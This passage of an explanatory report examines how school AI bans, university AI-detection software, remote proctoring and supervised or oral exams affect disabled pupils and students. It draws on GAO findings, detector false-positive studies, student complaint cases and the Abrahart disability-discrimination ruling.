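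Some teachers know about the plan but disagree with it. Staff in many of the districts the GAO visited had colleagues who thought assistive technology gave disabled pupils an unfair advantage. Officials at a federally funded technology centre said some educators regard it as "cheating", and were concerned that schools often refuse requests for text-to-speech. A ban on AI could strengthen that attitude, because the school is telling everyone that pupils should do the work themselves. More than half of the teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI.

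#### Will he use it in front of his friends?

Pupils who are allowed to use assistive technology may still choose not to. A high-school teacher told the GAO that some avoid it because they are embarrassed to be the only one wearing headphones, and then won't use it in tests either. Teachers at another school tried to get headphones for everybody. In one district, the stigma faded over ten years as all pupils received tablets and disabled children were no longer the only ones with a computer.

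Bans can reverse that progress, because the boy's open laptop then shows that he is exempt. Jones worries that schools might even move exempt pupils to another room to keep screens out of the classroom. Rodrigues fears that some children would "choose to suffer rather than being singled out".

Schools would avoid much of this if they allowed everyone to use AI for reading aloud, captions and dictation, a solution that would also suit the short story magazine. The boy would then need an exemption only for the rewriting.

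#### What if he has no plan?

A classmate who reads just as badly but has never been assessed is in a weaker position. She may have used the same program every day without telling anyone why. When the district switches off the rewriting feature, no team meets to discuss her and no document shows that she needed it. Andrew Kahn of Understood, an organisation for people with learning differences, points out that these tools can help pupils who have no formal plan.

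The classmate could ask for one of New York's "other necessary tools", or her parents could ask the school to evaluate her. Either way, somebody would have to recognise the problem and know about the process. Two thirds of the federally funded parent advice centres that answered a GAO survey said families always or often reported difficulty finding out which assistive technology might suit their child. A clause requiring a documented disability would make her position worse, because she would have to finish the process before getting any help.

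Her family's income matters too. In Los Angeles, a girl can use a chatbot at home on her own laptop if she stays signed out of her school account, but not on the district's laptop. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now leads the non-profit Digital Promise, told Klein that under New York's moratorium better-off children would have access to the technology anyway and "the poor kids" would suffer.

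### What is known about harm so far

There is little evidence that bans have taken tools from disabled pupils. In May 2026, after a wave of restrictions on phones and screens, Mollenkamp had found no pupil blocked from using an assistive device because of them. The AI moratoriums came later and go further in restricting software. The reports on their first weeks describe fears for disabled pupils but no case of a pupil losing a tool.

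This is little reassurance. If a pupil loses a feature in September, the only sign may be worse work by spring, and a classmate without a plan may never appear in any record. The usual ways of complaining are also unreliable at the moment. Mollenkamp cites a government watchdog's finding that the federal office that reviews civil rights complaints dismissed 90% of student complaints in late 2025, partly because of staff cuts.

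The GAO's findings are the best evidence of what is likely to go wrong, because the staff it interviewed had seen these failures happen. Special education teachers at one school described several pupils who started communicating late because they didn't get assistive technology until high school. The teachers thought these pupils could have joined general education classes much sooner. But the GAO visited only eight districts, which do not represent the country, and it did its research before the bans. Its report shows that schools often fail to provide technology that pupils already have a right to, but it can't be used to estimate how many more failures an AI ban would cause.

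Some disabled pupils may also benefit from the moratoriums, though nobody has measured this either. A struggling reader who used to spend lessons alone with a chatbot might get more of a teacher's attention, which many of the campaigners want.

Both districts have promised to review their rules during the school year. In New York, a coalition of students, parents, teachers and others will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. The city plans to evaluate the high-school pilots but has announced no similar check on whether exempt pupils get their tools. Los Angeles will survey parents, pupils and staff about AI, according to *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026), and its AI committee next meets on 9 December. Either district could learn a lot by asking IEP teams which tools stopped working in September and how long each pupil waited to get them back.

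## How do AI rules, detectors and supervised exams affect disabled university students?

A degree should show what its holder can do, but students can now hand in good work without doing much of it themselves. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey for the Higher Education Policy Institute, 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. Most used it for help, such as explaining concepts (61%) or structuring their thoughts (39%), but 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assessment, up from 3% two years earlier.

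England's university regulator, the Office for Students, drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students for *Making AI work for students* (2026), produced with the sector body Advance HE. It found that students can complete many assessments "to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement, sometimes in minutes (quoted in Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*).

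Universities have responded to AI by restricting its use, trying to detect it and moving assessment into supervised rooms. Each of these measures can put disabled students at a disadvantage. Morgan cites a figure that at least one in five UK students reports a disability. In the survey, 65% of students agreed that AI had changed their assessment a lot.

### Bans and lists of permitted tools

A rule against generative AI is hard to obey because ordinary programs now contain it, and Morgan gives Microsoft Word as an example. A dyslexic student might dictate a paragraph, accept spelling corrections and then click a button to make a sentence clearer. Only the last step is likely to involve a generative model, but to the student all three look like features of the same program.

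Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text, causes similar confusion. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a student who used Grammarly believing that the university allowed this for people whose first language was not English. The university gave the coursework zero, and the OIA upheld the student's complaint. A dyslexic student could easily assume that they were allowed to use it too.

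A list of permitted uses is fairer than a ban, especially if it names functions such as dictation instead of products. But the OIA's *Casework note* advises that universities will often need detailed guidance for individual courses or modules, so a student taking six modules may have six sets of rules to follow. That is a lot to ask of someone with ADHD who already struggles to keep track of deadlines. The OIA tells universities to consider whether a disability affected a student's understanding of what was allowed.

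Morgan points out that a university's duty to make reasonable adjustments is anticipatory, meaning that the university must think about disabled students before it introduces a rule. A university that bans AI first and deals with requests for exemptions later is probably doing this in the wrong order.

Some students avoid help they are allowed to use. Of those surveyed, 42% said fear of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Morgan worries that disabled students, who often already feel they have to justify their support, will give it up.

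### How detectors score a text

Plagiarism software can show a panel the source a student copied, but an AI detector can give only a probability because there is no source to show. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. Every text a detector attributed to AI was therefore a false positive.

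| How the detector works | Number tested | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how predictable the words are to a language model | 4 | 99.8% to 100% |
| Compares such probabilities in subtler ways, for example between two models | 6 | 0.0% to 25.2% |
| Learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing | 3 | 16.7% to 93.1% |

The researchers ran the detectors without tuning them, which may explain some of the worst results. They also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected by hand. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. So a support worker's proofreading could raise or lower the score of a disabled student's essay, even if no AI was used.

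Some commercial detectors are much more accurate. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and was no more likely to flag international applicants by mistake than others. Goldbach cites an older test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. That figure is a poor guide to GPTZero today, although Isley and colleagues counted only the essays it flagged with high confidence, and applicants to a competitive master's programme are practised writers.

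Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors. Disabled students may not be any safer, because lecturers will still suspect students of using AI. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge which essays AI had written. Of the essays that staff thought were more likely written by AI than by a person, the detector GPTZero classed only 67.8% as AI-generated. Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

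### Do detectors accuse disabled writers more often?

The evidence is very limited. Many autistic people say that others mistake their writing for a machine's, and the only direct test appears to be in Chambers and Kelley (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

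The gap is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra false accusation for every 200 posts of equal length, assuming people wrote all the posts. Nobody checked who was autistic, and some autistic people will have posted in the general forums, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The two groups also wrote about different subjects, which could have made the measured gap larger or smaller.

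Chambers and Kelley found no sign that autistic people write in a more formulaic and therefore more predictable way, which is the usual explanation. Posts from the autistic forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others.

Their percentages can't be applied to university essays, because a detector's error rate can vary widely with the kind of writing. The OpenAI detector was wrong about fewer than 2% of Reddit posts, but when Park, Jeong and Kim tested what appears to be the same detector, it wrongly flagged 93.1% of their academic manuscripts. Universities need a test of current commercial detectors on essays by students whose disabilities are known.

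There seems to be no similar study of dyslexic students or of people who dictate their essays. Detector companies may not be able to fill this gap alone. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the tool wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole documents. But the company did not train it specifically on neurodivergent students' writing and had no medical histories to use in checking for bias, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database.

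#### What a 1% error rate means for one student

Suppose a student writes eight essays in a year, all honestly, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a student who submits 24 essays over three years has about a 21% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If the rate for autistic students were 1.5%, their chance in a single year of eight essays would be about 11%.

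A detector's flags are probably not independent, because a detector that flags one essay for its writer's style will probably flag that writer's other essays too. In the extreme case, it would flag every essay by 1% of students and none by anyone else. The average flag rate would still be 1%, but a few students would be accused repeatedly.

This may have happened to an autistic student in a second OIA case summary, also titled *AI and academic misconduct*. Detection software had flagged one of the student's earlier essays, but the university had accepted that no AI was involved. When the software flagged another, the student sent in planning notes but could not attend the disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel gave the essay zero. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the notes and had relied on comparisons with other essays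 without letting the student see all of that evidence. The university reconsidered the case and cleared the student.

Better software can't remove the problem entirely, Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues. The argument applies a standard inequality:

false-positive rate for a student ≥ detection rate − distance between the student's writing and AI's

The distance runs from 0, when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and the distance for a student's writing is 0.85, it must wrongly flag at least 5% of that student's essays. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how many students write that much like a chatbot. GPTZero's results suggest that few of the master's applicants did. The limit also applies only to a detector that judges a single text, so a university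 can avoid it by looking at drafts or talking to the student.

Even a good detector's flag is weak evidence by itself. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 80 guilty students and nine innocent ones. English universities usually decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, so a panel that relied on the flag alone could find all 89 guilty, and about one in ten of those findings would be wrong. The OIA says that the university has to prove misconduct and should ask whether its assumptions about AI are biased against a disabled student's way of writing.

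### Handwritten, oral and supervised exams

Supervised exams avoid most of these disputes over who wrote what. The law firm Steptoe reports in *AI and plagiarism in higher education* that in the United States, sales of "blue books", the booklets for handwritten exam answers, have risen significantly and some professors are choosing oral exams.

Each exam format suits some disabled students and shuts out others. Handwriting is painful or impossible for many people with arthritis, tremors or dyspraxia, and a blind student can't reread their own handwriting. A dyslexic student without a spell-checker may avoid the right word because they can't spell it. Time limits are hard on students who tire quickly or use a screen reader. An oral exam may give a dyslexic student who speaks well a mark that better reflects their knowledge, but it can be an ordeal for someone with a stammer or social anxiety,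 and an autistic student may need longer to process each question than the examiner expects.

Universities already know how to adjust exams, such as by offering extra time, rest breaks, a smaller room, a reader or scribe, or a computer with the internet switched off. Dictation and text-to-speech can run on that computer without a chatbot. Examiners can provide the questions for an oral exam in advance or in writing.

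A student who needed no adjustments for coursework may need several of these adjustments for an exam, and will have to disclose a disability to get them. A department that replaces essays with exams therefore creates more requests for its university's disability service.

#### Exams at home

Remote proctoring lets students sit a supervised exam at home, which helps those who find travel exhausting or need their own equipment. The software typically blocks other programs, films the student through the webcam and reports unusual behaviour to the university.

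Exam-monitoring software can work against disabled students. A lock that blocks other programs may block a screen reader or dictation software. Someone with a tic moves a lot, someone with ADHD may look away to concentrate, and a blind student may never look at the screen. If the software treats such behaviour as suspicious, the student has to explain a disability to show they didn't cheat, as with an AI detector. A university can reduce the risk by testing the software with each student's equipment beforehand and having a trained person review every alert, but it should also offer a room on campus to take the exam.

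### Natasha Abrahart's case

The leading British case on adjusting assessments is the High Court's *University of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024). Natasha Abrahart was a physics student at Bristol with depression and social anxiety disorder. In her second year, a compulsory laboratory module required her to discuss each of five experiments in an interview of up to 25 minutes. She also had to take part in a group presentation in a 329-seat lecture theatre.

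She did not speak at her first interview, in October 2017, and scored 8 out of 20, although the rest of her work on the experiment was satisfactory. Staff were worried and repeatedly urged her to seek help. According to the equality regulator, the EHRC, they discussed examining her in another way but took no steps to do it. They kept marking her down while they waited for a report from the disability service, even though her condition made it very hard for her to approach that service. She took her own life on 30 April 2018, the day of the presentation, aged 20.

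Her father sued, and in 2022 the county court found that the university had discriminated against her and awarded £50,000 in damages. The High Court dismissed Bristol's appeal in February 2024, without ruling on a separate negligence claim.

#### Competence standards

British law does not require a university to adjust a competence standard, the ability a course exists to test, but it does require reasonable adjustments to the method of testing it. The University of Bristol argued that explaining and defending results aloud was itself a competence standard because professional scientists have to do it.

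The courts settled this by looking at what the module assessed. One aim of the physics degree concerned written and spoken presentation, but the university's documents did not assign that aim to this module, and the marking scheme gave no marks for speaking well. The lecturer in charge accepted that students had to communicate critically about their work, though not necessarily by speaking. The interviews were therefore a way of finding out what students knew, and Bristol could have used another method, such as written questions.

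The judge set out three things to establish about any disputed assessment:

1. which ability it measures
2. what standard the student has to reach
3. which parts of the process are only methods of checking whether the student has reached it.

#### What the ruling means for oral exams

Universities can still hold oral exams. A department that teaches spoken presentation, lists it as an aim and marks it can insist that students reach the required standard in it. But it can't add "oral communication" to every module to avoid making adjustments, because a standard that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage must be a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

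Abrahart's case arose years before ChatGPT, so the courts did not consider oral exams as a defence against AI. A university could now argue that it needs oral exams to be sure who did the work. That is a good reason for supervision, but an examiner in the room can supervise a student who types answers just as well as one who speaks them, so security alone seems unlikely to justify refusing to let a disabled student type. Complaints about fairness to classmates are also unlikely to succeed. Under official guidance quoted in the judgment, other students' interests are normally irrelevant unless an adjustment would put them at a significant disadvantage.

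The ruling also helps students who have no diagnosis yet. The judge said that universities may often ask for medical or other expert evidence, but that "what a disabled person says and/or does is evidence" too. In an urgent or severe case, that evidence may be enough to require the university to act.

#### The position in the United States

In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act similarly require universities to make reasonable changes for disabled students, but universities do not have to drop essential academic requirements. Under a Section 504 regulation, exams should measure what a student with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills has achieved in the course, unless those skills are what the exam is meant to test.

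A recent American case about AI was decided largely on fair procedure. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, received zero for a history essay he had written with help from a university tutor. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, while two detectors his parents tried gave 0%. In January 2026 the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court, overturned Adelphi's finding against him and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The court found that Adelphi had ignored the parents' results, denied Newby an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. It also found that a later email from his professor had undermined the accusation. The judge did not have to consider whether the detector was biased against autistic writers.

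### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has stopped trying to control AI in every assessment. Under its two-lane model, as Morgan describes it, staff use secure assessments to confirm under controlled conditions what students have learned. In open assessments, the university expects students to learn with AI. Staff consider whether the whole degree programme gives them enough confidence in a student, so not every essay has to be cheat-proof. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend a similar mix, with some assessments free of AI and others in which students are expected to use it.

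The open lane is a clear improvement for disabled students. They can use the same tools as everyone else without disclosing anything, and nobody has a reason to run their essays through a detector. They also need no special permission for mediated authorship, in which AI helps to word a student's own thinking.

The secure lane carries more risk because, if a few supervised assessments decide whether someone graduates, a badly chosen format does more damage than it would among dozens of essays. A student with chronic fatigue might do excellent work in the open lane all year and then fail because the only secure assessment is a three-hour handwritten exam. But having fewer secure assessments also gives staff more time to design each one well and arrange adjustments before term starts. Sydney could find out which effect is stronger by comparing disabled and non-disabled students' marks in each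 lane.

English universities may soon face closer scrutiny on this. According to Marshall's *A chance to get it right on meeting expectations on disability inclusion* (2026), the Office for Students is preparing a statement of what it expects on disability.

### Is this format part of what we assess?

Staff can ask whether the format of each secure assessment is part of what they are assessing. The table shows how this question applies to three examples.

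| Assessment | What it measures | What staff could adjust | What they need not adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a patient's blood | Doing the procedure safely | Equipment, seating, how they give instructions | The standard of safety |
| A French oral | Fluency in spoken French | Place, audience, questions in advance | The level of fluency |
| A history essay | Knowledge and argument | Handwriting, time limit, spelling | The quality of the argument |

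The clinical test resembles one of the judge's examples, changing a car wheel. A written paper can't show that someone can do it, so dropping the practical test would be unreasonable. But staff may still need to change how they run the test. If speed is part of the skill, as it can be in an emergency, the student can't ask for more time.

The judge also considered a French oral exam. If it tests fluency in speech, the student has to speak, but perhaps to one examiner instead of three. If it tests the ability to communicate face to face in French, there might be a case for letting a deaf student use sign language.

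The essay is the hardest of the three because departments set essays for different reasons. Few history lecturers would say they are testing handwriting or spelling, so a computer with a spell-checker is an easy adjustment to allow. An outline from a chatbot is harder to allow because the structure may be part of the argument. A lecturer who only wants to know whether the student understands the causes of a war could accept a recorded talk or a supervised conversation instead. If the lecturer does want an essay, the module's aims and marking scheme should state which parts of the writing count before a student has to ask.
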